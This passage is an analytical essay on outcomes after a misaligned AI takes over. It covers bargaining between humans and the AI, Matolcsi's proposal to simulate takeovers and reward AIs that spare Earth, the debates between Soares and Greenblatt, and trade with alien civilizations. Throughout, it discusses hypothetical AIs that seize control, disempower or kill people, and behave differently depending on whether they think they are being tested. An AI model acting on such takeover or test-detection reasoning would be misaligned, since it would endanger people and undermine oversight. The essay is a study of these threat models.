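Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from political science in which war gives each side some chance of winning everything, minus its losses from fighting. Let p be the humane side's chance of winning, and let c and d be the humane side's and its opponent's losses from fighting, as fractions of everything at stake. The humane side should accept any share above p − c, and the opponent should offer up to p + d. If the humane side has a 5% chance of winning and each side would lose 2% by fighting, both would prefer any division that gave the humane side between 3% and 7% to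 war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly concludes, following the political scientist James Fearon, that rational rivals should divide what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their military strength.

Humans who have no chance of winning can get at most d, the share of its resources the AI would lose by fighting them. If they could at most delay the AI by a year, and a year were worth a billionth of its resources, they could get at most a billionth for staying peaceful. At that stage, bargaining would get them about as much as slight kindness from the AI would.

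Barnett is more optimistic about settlements because war wastes resources that both sides could keep. If transformative AI arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%. According to one reply, an AI that wanted the same resources as humans and could eliminate them at some cost would rather negotiate, but probably wouldn't offer good terms. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, humanity would need about 5% of the world's land, at a time when the AI was growing fastest and wanted Earth's resources most. If the AI had spread its computers widely enough, threatening to destroy them might not persuade it to offer that much land.

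Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this idea more precise. A settlement guarantees each side only what it would get if negotiations failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. In Mohseni's model, an AI that needs nothing from humans and doesn't care about them will leave them better off than before only if

the damage they can do to it > the share of resources they need.

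Damage here is measured as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Better technology would reduce the share of resources that humans need. If AI made humans' resources a thousand times as productive, they could live as well as before on a thousandth of them. But a more capable AI also produces more, so the same act of sabotage would reduce its output by a smaller fraction.

Humanity couldn't live on 0.01% of Earth's resources, but 0.01% of the reachable universe is 10^18 star systems, or ten times the break-even share. A humane side should therefore bargain early, while it can still do serious damage, and ask for a share of the galaxies the AI later acquires.

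### Selling zinc to a superintelligence

Humans would have more influence if they made something the AI wanted. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If governments can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by ignoring it, the AI will buy the zinc.

An AI too powerful to punish might still hold back if humans could move their mines to a rival AI's territory. Taking everything would bring it the most now but drive people away. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, T what it gets each period by taking only part, and s what it gets each period after people have left. If δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one, it will take only part as long as

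δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

A patient AI would tax people rather than rob them, because people who have lost everything produce less. Suppose the AI can either take S = 10 now and s = 1 in each later period, or collect T = 4 in every period. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if its discount factor δ, the value it places on a unit next period relative to a unit now, is at least two thirds. The same condition applies to an AI with no rivals.

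Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that deals with humans only once and has no stake in their future. Even then, humans could refuse to mine more zinc than they need for themselves until the AI paid in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it is patient enough, it will pay. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

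This conclusion depends heavily on the AI continuing to need human miners. Thompson argues that it would leave the mining to people because it would have better uses for its time, such as designing starships. But an AI short of time could build more machines. Soares responds to hopes of trade by arguing that a capable AI will take its trading partner apart once it can make a better one from the same atoms.

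Suppose that after taking everything, the AI staffs the mines with robots and gets 6 each period instead of 1. It now gets 10 immediately and 6 each period from then on, compared with 4 each period if it keeps the humans. By Thompson's own inequality, it will take everything however patient it is, and a patient AI gains more by doing so than an impatient one. Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, but it might still want the land under the mines.

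Where Thompson's argument works, it protects only people the AI finds useful, who could include slaves. Thompson expects a patient AI to give slaves food, healthcare and education if this increases their output. Zinc miners would have little to trade for a million galaxies, whatever share of Earth they kept.

### Promises that would have to last

A humane side that bargained early would still have to make sure the AI kept its side of the deal. Suppose the humane side now has a 10% chance of winning a war, but in ten years the chance will be one in a million. The AI offers it 5% of the universe. After ten years the AI could take everything back at little risk, so the humane side may prefer to fight immediately. Goldstein considers this problem especially serious with AIs because their abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

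War could also start because nobody knows how strong an AI is, so the two sides disagree about who would win. Rules that limit wars between countries often depend on similarities between the sides. For example, two armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities. Goldstein restricts the argument to AIs about as powerful as humanity, since a much stronger one would have little or no need to bargain.

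AIs might be better than governments at making binding promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the possibility that AIs will use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to verify one another's commitments. They could also bargain over the specification for a successor that they train together. A paperclip maximizer and a humane AI might agree on a successor that devotes 95% of its resources to paperclips and 5% to happy minds, and then hand over control to it. If both could verify the successor's goals, it wouldn't matter which of them would otherwise have become stronger. Human governments would find this harder because they would probably have to trust an AI to check the successor for them.

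A humane AI's own copies might not stay humane. Mohseni finds that if variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, generous variants will last only while something reliably penalizes the selfish ones. Human monitors could impose that penalty, as could customers who would stop using a selfish AI, but after a takeover there might be neither. A humane side that had won 1% of the universe could then lose that share to its own successors.

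### What 1% would do

If a humane faction kept 1% of resources, it could match the byproduct suffering in the running example by filling its territory with ordinary good lives, or by using a thousandth of its share for optimized minds. A faction with only a 1% chance of winning a war could therefore restore the dilution argument, provided that it got a share of resources proportional to that chance and kept it.

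The faction could consist of a single AI and no humans, if that AI kept a real concern for happiness from its training while a hundred others did not. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave at most an 80% chance that several groups would compete instead of one AI taking over. The commenter still expected competing AIs to work together to disempower humanity, citing European colonial powers, which conquered other peoples despite constantly fighting one another.

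Competition might also make it harder for people to survive. Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs would gain little as a group by all industrializing a few days sooner, but one that got a few days ahead of the others could take a much larger share. An AI with no rivals would lose less by waiting while it moved people to safety. In a race, a humane AI would lose territory if it stopped for a month to build shelters, but it could keep up if it let everyone die and planned to create happy minds later.

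## Payment promised by worlds where alignment succeeded

Humans who had lost control to a paperclip maximizer would have very little to offer it in return for sparing them, so any compensation would have to come from someone else. One candidate is a humanity that aligned its AI, in a world the maximizer can never visit or signal. A deal between the two would be acausal trade. Greenblatt's hopes for human survival after a takeover rest largely on such deals.

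In ordinary trade, each side delivers because the other will notice if it doesn't. Parties who can't communicate lack this check, but they can still reason about each other. Suppose the successful humans will make paperclips only if they work out that an AI like the maximizer would spare its own humans. They have the technology to study such AIs closely, for example by simulating them, and the maximizer can work out that they might. If it is the sort of AI that spares humans, their study of AIs like it will show this, and they will make paperclips. Killing everyone would mean it was not that sort of AI, so they would make none. Each side can therefore get something it wants without any contact between the two worlds.

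The humans who succeeded at alignment might live in a distant part of a very large universe. They might also live in another branch of the universe, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) contains the most concrete version of the offer. Suppose humanity aligns its AI, settles a large part of the reachable universe, and uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are detailed enough to fool a young AI. In some of them, an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.

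To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people alone. Then, before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is a simulation, it must rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it fails, they stop it and give it, at most, a computer to run on.

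Now suppose that a paperclip maximizer really has taken over Earth. It knows that successful civilizations might run such tests, and it can't tell whether it is in one. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability p and gives up one with probability 1 − p. Each planet is worth the same to a maximizer with linear value, so it should spare Earth if

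10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11.

A 10% chance of being in a simulation would be enough reason for even an AI without kindness to leave Earth alone, since it could still take the rest of the universe. As it spreads, it will become more confident that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so many galaxies, but by then it will already have bound itself to spare Earth.

The value of p depends on how many simulations there are. Suppose that a fraction q of civilizations like ours succeed, and that each of them runs n simulated takeovers. Then

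p = qn ÷ (qn + 1 − q).

If half of the worlds succeed at alignment and each of those runs two simulations, p is two thirds. If only 1% succeed, each of those must run ten simulations to raise p just above 1/11, and could owe as many as 100 planets.

The condition for sparing Earth can also be written without simulations:

q × planets each successful civilization pays > (1 − q) × planets each real AI gives up.

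For an AI with linear value, only the total payment matters. One simulation paying 100 planets would influence it as much as ten paying ten planets each. Soares made this point in the comments. Matolcsi agrees about ideally consistent maximizers but would run many simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might consider only what its own actions cause. Such an AI would have no interest in being the right sort of AI, but it could still care about a reward that its actions would bring if it were in a simulation.

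The figure of ten planets is invented, and the AI may require more to make up for the delay to its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in a hundred million of everything within reach. He thinks survivors could easily give it one part in ten million as compensation.

### An older version with punishments

Matolcsi traces the idea to messages that Rolf Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007. The blog where Nelson published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) also has an early draft of the argument, built around a puzzle. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would succeed, and the other would accidentally build a machine that cares only about its own reward. Nobody can tell which is which, so a coin toss decides who gets the job.

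Suppose that Alice is the competent one. Before the toss, she announces that if she wins, her AI will build the machine Bob would have built, show that machine what it would have seen if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it lets people live. The machine gets a reward of 1 for taking over and ignoring everyone, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonable freedom. If p is the probability that Alice won, ignoring people gives the machine an expected reward of 1 − p. It does better by letting people live if p is above 0.001, and a fair coin should make p far higher than that.

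Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of working but might be worth trying, given what was at stake. An AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. Its programmers, sure that their world was real, might have built that belief into it as an axiom. It might have goals that only things outside any simulation could satisfy, or make large numbers of simulated copies of itself. Nelson found that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004 with a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this.

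Nick Bostrom briefly discusses the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators will reward.

Nelson's simulators punish the AI for refusing, while Matolcsi's only reward it for agreeing. Matolcsi wants the AI to be glad the simulators created it even if it refuses. The difference matters because a sophisticated AI may ignore threats as a policy to avoid inviting more, but has no similar reason to turn down a good offer.

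### How rare the payers might be

Soares argued in an earlier post that no theory of rational choice makes an AI generous. It will trade with humans only if the trade gets it more of what it wants. Humans can't ask it for half the universe and promise to give back part of that half, because the AI would receive less than it gave. Matolcsi accepts this, but in his proposal the offer comes from humans in worlds where alignment succeeded, who already have a universe of their own and ask for only one planet.

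Soares's main objection is that there may be hardly any payers of this kind. Someone can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without thinking it succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches that start from today. An engineer who hasn't inspected a bridge might give it a 50% chance of holding, even though it would hold in nearly every branch or in almost none. Similarly, people may be unsure whether alignment will succeed when the outcome is nearly settled.

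Suppose success required 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds. The successful branches would have 2^−75 of the total weight, about one part in 4 × 10^22. If the survivors in those branches offered the AI all 10^22 star systems within reach, the offer would be worth about a quarter of a star system to it after discounting for the branches' rarity.

If the delay costs the AI one part in a hundred million, the offer fails with far fewer coincidences. With 27, even the survivors' whole universe would be too small a payment. If they were willing to pay only one part in ten million of it, four coincidences would be enough to make the offer fail.

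Matolcsi replied that the payers don't have to come from branches that split off today. They could belong to a civilization that split from ours 200 years ago, if it was similar enough for his proposal to be evidence of what its people would offer. The survivors could also simulate civilizations less competent than their own. A real AI that saw incompetent humans around it then couldn't conclude that humans always fail.

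He and Greenblatt also thought that 75 coincidences was far too many. Greenblatt gave the example of Soares, whose parents might have had a different child but for a tiny amount of quantum randomness a few decades ago. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, a handful of such accidents can change that risk by far more than 2^−75. Matolcsi added that if humanity's fate were so firmly settled, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

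Soares answered that 75 was the point at which survivors could no longer offer enough in exchange for a star. He hadn't meant it as an estimate, although he guessed that branches in which the same people survived would be rarer still. He agreed that 50 years of chance events could produce quite different people, but saw another problem. Survivors whose branch split off recently would feel close to the people who died, but would be very few. If the split came long ago, there would be more survivors, but they would have far more failed civilizations to rescue.

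The reply about Soares's career is a convincing objection to an estimate as extreme as 2^−75, but it doesn't show that worlds offering such a trade are common. Greenblatt admitted that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. At that rate, even the survivors' whole universe would be worth only a hundredth as much to the AI as one hundred-millionth of its own.

Greenblatt therefore suggested a wider insurance pool. Suppose three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If they all agree beforehand that any planet that succeeds will pay the AIs on the others to spare people, each planet's chance of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because everyone is safe unless all three fail. Soares doubted that competent civilizations would join such a pool with humanity. He compared it to healthy people buying cancer insurance together with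 a lifelong smoker who already had a tumor. He also expected the failures to be strongly correlated. Greenblatt replied that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of the civilizations that look about as competent as ours should survive. If so, they could cover a loss of one part in 100 million by paying about one part in 100,000 of what they owned.

### Paperclips, obelisks and a chamber full of gas

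The survivors would also have to know what to pay. Soares pointed out that the AIs in the failed worlds would want different things. Perhaps 1% would want paperclips, another 1% giant gold obelisks, and so on through a very long list. Survivors would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts in any given branch.

In Matolcsi's version, humans in worlds where alignment succeeded simulate a random selection of the AIs that humans might have built, and give each one that spares the simulated Earth ten planets to use for its own goal. If 1% of real AIs want obelisks, about 1% of the simulated ones will too. Obelisk makers therefore have the same chance of being in a simulation as any other AI, and the same reason to spare Earth. The number of possible goals makes no difference, because a goal that is rare among the simulated AIs is equally rare among real ones.

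Soares then argued that the two lists wouldn't match. He compared the problem to gas that somebody compressed into one corner of a chamber long ago. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas today, but enormously harder to pick one of the few that could have come from that corner. Similarly, survivors might spread their payments over countless plausible AIs that almost never exist, leaving next to nothing for the ones that do. A real AI would then be nearly certain that it wasn't in a simulation.

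Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same problem when it observes its own world. It may notice that its planet has a certain gravity and that its makers have two eyes, but it doesn't know whether those details are more typical of real worlds or of simulated ones. If they are equally likely in both, they give it no reason to change its estimate of p.

Soares also argued that humans with present technology couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators are a civilization that controls galaxies, and the AI they have to fool has only just taken over one planet. The simulators could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning, though he isn't sure that would be ethical. If no computer simulation were good enough, they could let life evolve on real planets under a false sky. And a young AI can't be sure what kinds of computer exist outside its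 world, or even whether physics is the same there.

The victorious AI might also run simulations. One commenter imagined it filling its universe with simulated young AIs and rewarding them for ignoring humans. A young AI would then have reason to think it was in one of these simulations. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer more than the victorious AI, because the reward is the part that takes the most resources and some people would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that values resources linearly has no such attachment to any particular planet.

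His defense works best for an AI that reasons carefully about where it might be. He admits that an AI might simply dismiss the whole argument, as many politically shrewd people would. It might also kill billions of people while seizing power, since losing a few promised planets would matter little compared with the risk that a rival would win. Nelson made a similar concession in 2007, when he said that no human would accept his reasoning and asked only whether a machine might.

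### Who would pay after they were safe

People who are afraid that an AI will kill their children would gladly promise ten planets to prevent it. A million years later, they would be safe whether or not they kept the promise, and Soares suspected that they would find better uses for the planets. He thought one big universe might be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, in which case dividing resources between worlds would reduce the total.

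Matolcsi needs only a few of them to disagree. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 people would own one part in a hundred million of it. He intends to pay, and he published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and take it as evidence that some people intend to pay.

A commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult earnings on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise if it took only one hundred-millionth of his wealth. The commenter doubted even that, because later utilitarians would have a use for every galaxy. Another commenter, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, advised against binding promises because nobody yet understands the dangers of acausal trade, which include blackmail. Matolcsi settled for a weaker pledge to argue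 for the plan and put a significant part of his own resources into it if he reaches a future where alignment succeeded and no serious new objection has appeared.

The AI only needs to believe that the survivors are likely enough to keep such a pledge. If it thinks there is a 50% chance they will, they can make up for its doubt by doubling their offer.

### Where Soares and Matolcsi ended up

Partway through the discussion, Soares posted a summary of his objections. He thought the AI was more likely to store copies of human minds and sell them to aliens it met in space.

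Matolcsi then proposed a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right about the mismatch between real and simulated AIs. While they were working out the terms in private, Matolcsi convinced Soares that survivors could direct their payments at AIs that really occur. In the extreme case, survivors could hide, wait until some alien species was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. An AI that couldn't tell such cases from its own should accept the trade. Soares wrote that part of his own argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect", and they never ran the bet.

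He maintained that survivors who are going to find alien AIs in space don't need to hide. They can introduce themselves, buy the stored minds of the AI's makers for a star, and look after those minds. He conceded that the share of aliens who would do this for humans, because of something like a contract, is "not vanishingly small". Others might buy human minds for strange purposes of their own, so he still expected the result to be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi would run some simulations anyway, to influence AIs that find no friendly aliens within reach.

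Greenblatt and Soares reached a looser agreement in a separate exchange. Both thought kindness somewhere in the universe was more likely than insurance to save humans. Greenblatt's wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering given his own view of the risks, and 20% given Soares's.

### What the planets buy

A maximizer that accepts the deal leaves one planet alone and turns the rest of the universe into paperclips. Matolcsi would give it ten planets for leaving people alone, fewer if it killed some of them along the way, and two if it permanently left even a small population alive and free. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind, but he doesn't ask it to make anyone's life as good as possible. The people it spared might have excellent lives, but even a whole star would be far too small a share to outweigh the byproducts in the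 running example.

Matolcsi acknowledges that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. The AI accepts only if it gains more planets than it gives up, on average across the worlds, so humans must give it more planets than they save. In the running example, each planet they give could have held optimized minds worth 1,000 times as much as ordinary good lives on a spared Earth. Matolcsi would make the trade because he also cares, in a more ordinary way, about his friends and their children not being killed. Habryka suggested that someone who wanted more Earths could much more easily recreate Earth in the successful world. That would create more human lives, but it wouldn't save anyone from being killed.

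The tests could also produce byproduct suffering in a future that would otherwise have little. Each test simulates a society of people and animals and ends with an AI seizing control. Matolcsi would prefer to use unfeeling imitations or willing actors from outside the simulation. If that let the AI tell it was in a simulation, he would give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. The AI itself might have to be conscious, because if the simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious one would know that its world was real. He would refuse to create an AI that could never be glad to exist, so if somebody built one in the real world, it could infer that it wasn't in a test and could safely kill everyone.

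One version of the proposal, meant for an AI whose only goal is its own survival or some large but limited task, would secure much more than a planet. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed the universe to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance if it only spared Earth, and give it at most 25% if it did neither. An AI that accepted the first offer would put humane agents in charge of nearly everything, and the value they created on purpose could then far exceed any that arose as a byproduct. But the offer gives no incentive to an AI that maximizes paperclips without limit. Greenblatt objected that any AI open to such an offer would get similar ones from many other simulators, who would compete by offering more. Matolcsi agreed that this version probably wouldn't work.

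The successful humans could try to buy a larger share from the maximizer itself. Suppose that 10% of civilizations succeed and the rest lose everything to paperclip maximizers. To get the break-even share of 1 in 100,000 in every failed world, each successful one would have to pay slightly more than 9 in 100,000 of its own universe. The expected amounts on the two sides are

0.1 × 9/100,000 = 0.9 × 1/100,000.

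A total utilitarian would gain nothing from this trade, because every optimized mind in a failed world would replace at least one in a successful world. Habryka argued more generally that trade between worlds can't increase humanity's share of the whole and only lets people choose where to have it.

People who mainly want to save lives would bargain only for Earth, since getting more galaxies wouldn't save anyone else. Those who mainly want less suffering would do better with a different trade, one that changes the AI's workers. Matolcsi's deal could therefore save billions of people and still leave the future's balance of good and bad dependent on how those workers felt.

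## Trade and borders with alien civilizations

The humans who would trade with the AI in Matolcsi's proposal live in places it can never visit, but it might be able to meet alien civilizations. If a paperclip maximizer from Earth keeps expanding, it may reach galaxies that another civilization already controls. Some of these civilizations may care about the welfare of other beings. They could create good lives in their own territory, and they might offer the AI something in exchange for allowing some in its territory.

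### When the AI would meet someone

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, and keep it unless another grabby civilization displaces them. The model's three unknowns are how many unlikely steps lead to such a civilization, how often one appears, and how fast it spreads.

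A step is hard if it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that life gets through n hard steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

Earth's history gives a rough count of the steps. On a planet where life succeeds, the wait for each hard step and the time left over at the end should all have the same average length, however difficult each step was:

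average wait = habitable time ÷ (n + 1).

Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 steps as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future, which makes humanity look strangely early. In the grabby aliens model, this is because expanding, or "grabby", civilizations will have taken all the space by then, which prevents later ones from arising. Humanity's date is then fairly typical of civilizations that arise before the space is taken, and this gives an estimate of how often grabby civilizations appear.

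Astronomers see no sign of grabby civilizations, which suggests that these civilizations spread fast. If they spread slowly, their light would arrive long before they did, and astronomers should see enormous altered regions. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so almost anyone they haven't yet reached will see nothing. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they travel at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and a civilization from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

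Soares reasoned more roughly in his 2022 essay, without having read the paper. He argued that aliens who started a billion years before humans are probably more than a billion light-years away, because otherwise they would be here by now. He expects the nearest aliens to be over 100 million light-years away, and treats a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light-years as the region at stake. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, the sphere would contain about 130,000 galaxies, near the bottom of their range. That is about 3.5 parts in a million of what an expansion from Earth at the speed of light could reach in an empty universe, which would reduce the figure of 10²² star systems to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶. The break-even share would stay the same, because it is a fraction of whatever the AI holds.

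There may be no neighbors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the likelihood of neighbors depends on how people should reason from their own existence. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and it makes neighbors almost certain. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. One version of it gives about an 85% chance that no grabby civilization is within reach. The main reason is that planets around small stars may be unsuitable for advanced life, in which case humanity isn't early and its timing doesn't need a deadline to explain it. If astronomers learned that such planets were suitable, this version would also predict neighbors.

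The empty sky might also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the absence of galaxy-sized energy use doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues also allow that if alien regions look only slightly different from wild space, their borders could be spreading more slowly than the model estimates, and astronomers might find them as long, faint arcs.

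### What the neighbors would be like

Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks the alignment problem is "hard but not that hard", and that some species have advantages humans lack. A hive mind, for example, wouldn't have to race against itself. If he is right, about one neighbor in three would be another AI that its makers failed to control.

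He is also unsure whether the other two thirds would feel anything. He puts the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at 25–33%, assuming his picture of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, and he gives about a one-in-four chance that it contains some. He guesses that humans would regard the most common kind of alien as kin, with a history and culture of its own, but that it would have no experiences.

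Soares gave odds for a future in which humanity never builds superintelligence. In that future he expects evolved aliens to take over this part of the universe with 50% probability and an AI built by aliens to do so with 30%, leaving humans in control the rest of the time. Combining these cases gives the following odds:

| Outcome | Parts out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Nearly the best possible future | 1 |
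| A lesser utopia | 5 |
| Pretty good | 7 |
| Mediocre, with a lot of experience | 5 |
| Mediocre, with little or no experience | 14 |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1 |

Even if evolved aliens accounted for every outcome worse than an empty universe, such outcomes would make up only about 6% of the futures those aliens controlled. But Soares scores futures on more than welfare. He thinks humans might, on reflection, be glad of unfeeling aliens who make fascinating conversation partners, so some of his good futures could contain no welfare at all.

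The good in alien space could still far outweigh the bad in the AI's space. Suppose two thirds of alien civilizations keep control of their AI, a quarter of those can feel, and a tenth of those spend 1% of their resources on optimized minds. Only one civilization in 60 would do this, but optimized minds would add an average value of 0.17 per unit of computation across all alien space. That is about 17 times the byproduct suffering in the running example.

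### What the AI could sell

When two civilizations that control galaxies meet, both have probably discovered nearly all possible technology. Soares expects them to trade rather than fight, since neither could easily destroy the other. Designs for engines or computers would have no trade value, but facts about particular places might. The AI could sell the history of life on Earth, or a map of the civilizations on the far side of its territory. But if a buyer wanted to know how intelligent species arise, the AI might run more simulations of evolution to find out, and these could involve a lot of suffering.

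The AI could also sell recordings of human minds, as Soares expects. Storing them would take so few resources that it wouldn't need much confidence in finding a buyer. If storage used a billionth of a star system, and there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would eventually trade a whole system for the recordings, the expected return would be a thousand times the resources used. The people in the recordings might wake up billions of years later, in several places at once, and possibly in places they would not have chosen.

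Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research include aliens among those who might pay an AI to spare humans, and he thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of possible payers cared. The reader who disagreed with his estimates gave only a 5–10% chance that an AI would keep people because of aliens, a figure that covers trade both with and without contact. The reader argued that such a trade would require a non-negligible fraction of aliens to be kind in a very specific way. They would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy beings existed somewhere else, because aliens who just wanted happy beings could make them at home.

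That objection is strong against aliens who care about total happiness. It is weaker against aliens who want to rescue individuals, as people rescue a stranded whale without asking whether the money could have produced more whales. Either way, selling recordings would do little to improve the balance in the AI's territory, because a recording feels nothing until somebody runs it, and the buyer would probably do that in its own territory.

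### When a buyer would rather stay at home

Territory is the most obvious thing for the AI to sell. If a caring civilization bought one or two average galaxies out of the AI's 130,000 and filled them with optimized minds, the happiness there would match the byproduct suffering in the running example. But as with buying galaxies from an AI in another world, the buyer would have to give up about as much matter as it got, so the trade would move happy minds across the border without creating more of them.

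Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates how much depends on this with a toy model, in which a civilization that spends resources on another's wants gets back x times as much of what it wants itself. The fraction of alien space that offers a return above x is

e^(−kx),

where k is a number the modeler chooses. If k is 1, 37% of alien space offers some profit and 14% at least doubles the investment. If k is 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. The model doesn't say which value is realistic. That depends on how different the two sides' needs are.

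Minds and paperclips may require very different resources. Minds run on energy, while a paperclip maximizer needs iron. Stars are mostly hydrogen, and fusing hydrogen into iron turns about 0.9% of its mass into energy, far more than making paperclips takes. While the AI is expanding, it can use the surplus to launch probes. Once neighbors surround it, it has nowhere to send them, so it should be willing to trade the energy for a little extra iron. Sending the energy to another galaxy would waste most of it and take millions of years, so the buyer would have to run its happy minds beside the AI's stars. If those minds did 1% of the computation in the AI's territory, they would outweigh the byproducts in the running example by a factor of a thousand.

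The buyer wouldn't trade much for this energy if it had a better source. Matter falling into a black hole can release around 40% of its mass as energy, so the buyer would give up at most about 2% of a star's iron for all the energy the AI got from fusing that star. An AI with no other use for the energy would still accept that trade. But an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi would need energy for the same reason as the buyer, and would have no surplus to sell.

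A caring neighbor could also pay for happier workers, as human survivors might with a small reserve. One suggestion is that if a civilization experiments on minds, another might pay it to use some future equivalent of anesthesia. If making the unhappy workers in the running example equally happy took a billionth of the AI's resources, it would add 20,000 times as much welfare as the buyer could create by using the same resources for optimized minds at home. Even a buyer who cared only about total happiness should therefore prefer the deal. The workers' happiness would also be deliberate rather than a byproduct, because somebody would have paid for it.

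The main difficulty is that the buyer arrives late. At half the speed of light, the AI would take 500 million years to spread across 250 million light-years, so workers near Earth might have finished long before anyone could offer to help them. But half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so the AI would have reached half its territory only in about the last 100 million years. If construction takes billions of years, most of the workers would still be there to benefit.

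Enforcement is harder, because a message from the border would take 250 million years to reach Earth, and an inspector would take longer. After about 100 billion years, cosmic expansion will have carried every group of galaxies out of reach of the others, but some stars will shine for trillions of years. An AI that had promised to treat its workers well could then go back to the design that uses fewer resources without any neighbor finding out. A buyer would do better to pay for work already done, or to build machines that run and guard its minds inside the AI's territory. As with the rival AIs that agree on a shared successor, both sides would need to be able to check what those machines would do.

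### Which side of the border counts

Suppose an indifferent AI and a caring alien civilization divide a region equally. The AI's half scores −0.01 per unit of computation. The aliens spend 1% of their half on optimized minds, so it scores 10. The whole region averages about +5, and the suffering the AI produces as a byproduct hardly affects that average. The AI's half still has a negative average, and it contains nothing that anyone made for the sake of welfare.

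Whether an indifferent AI's future contains deliberate value depends partly on where we draw its borders. Suppose aliens trade with the AI for the use of a galaxy and create happy minds there. If they buy the galaxy outright, those minds are in alien territory and don't count as part of the AI's future. If they rent it, or buy only its energy, the same minds do count, even though everyone's lives are the same in both cases.

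For most decisions, it is more useful to ask what a takeover would change. Good lives in distant alien galaxies would exist whether or not an AI took over Earth, so they shouldn't make a takeover look better. Trade between the AI and the aliens counts in a takeover's favor only to the extent that it produces more value than the aliens would have produced without it. The AI may also keep galaxies that the aliens would otherwise have used.

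### Whether anyone else was coming

Greenblatt ranks control by a misaligned AI somewhat below a future in which no civilization ever spreads from Earth, because aliens might have made better use of the space. He ranks it considerably above a future in which nobody ever uses the galaxies much. The comparison between the AI and no civilization from Earth comes down to whether

value of the AI's use > share others would have claimed × value of their use,

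with both values measured per unit of resources.

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden estimated the share using the self-indication assumption or forms of decision theory that give the same advice. He found that a civilization from Earth would get, on average, about 5% of everything it could reach. Without that civilization, others would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the name "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" for the idea that others will claim most resources whatever humanity does. The series it introduces puts the share that others would recover at 84%, mainly using Center on Long-Term Risk's model. If the self-sampling result of an 85% chance that nobody is within reach is right instead, the expected share is at most 15%.

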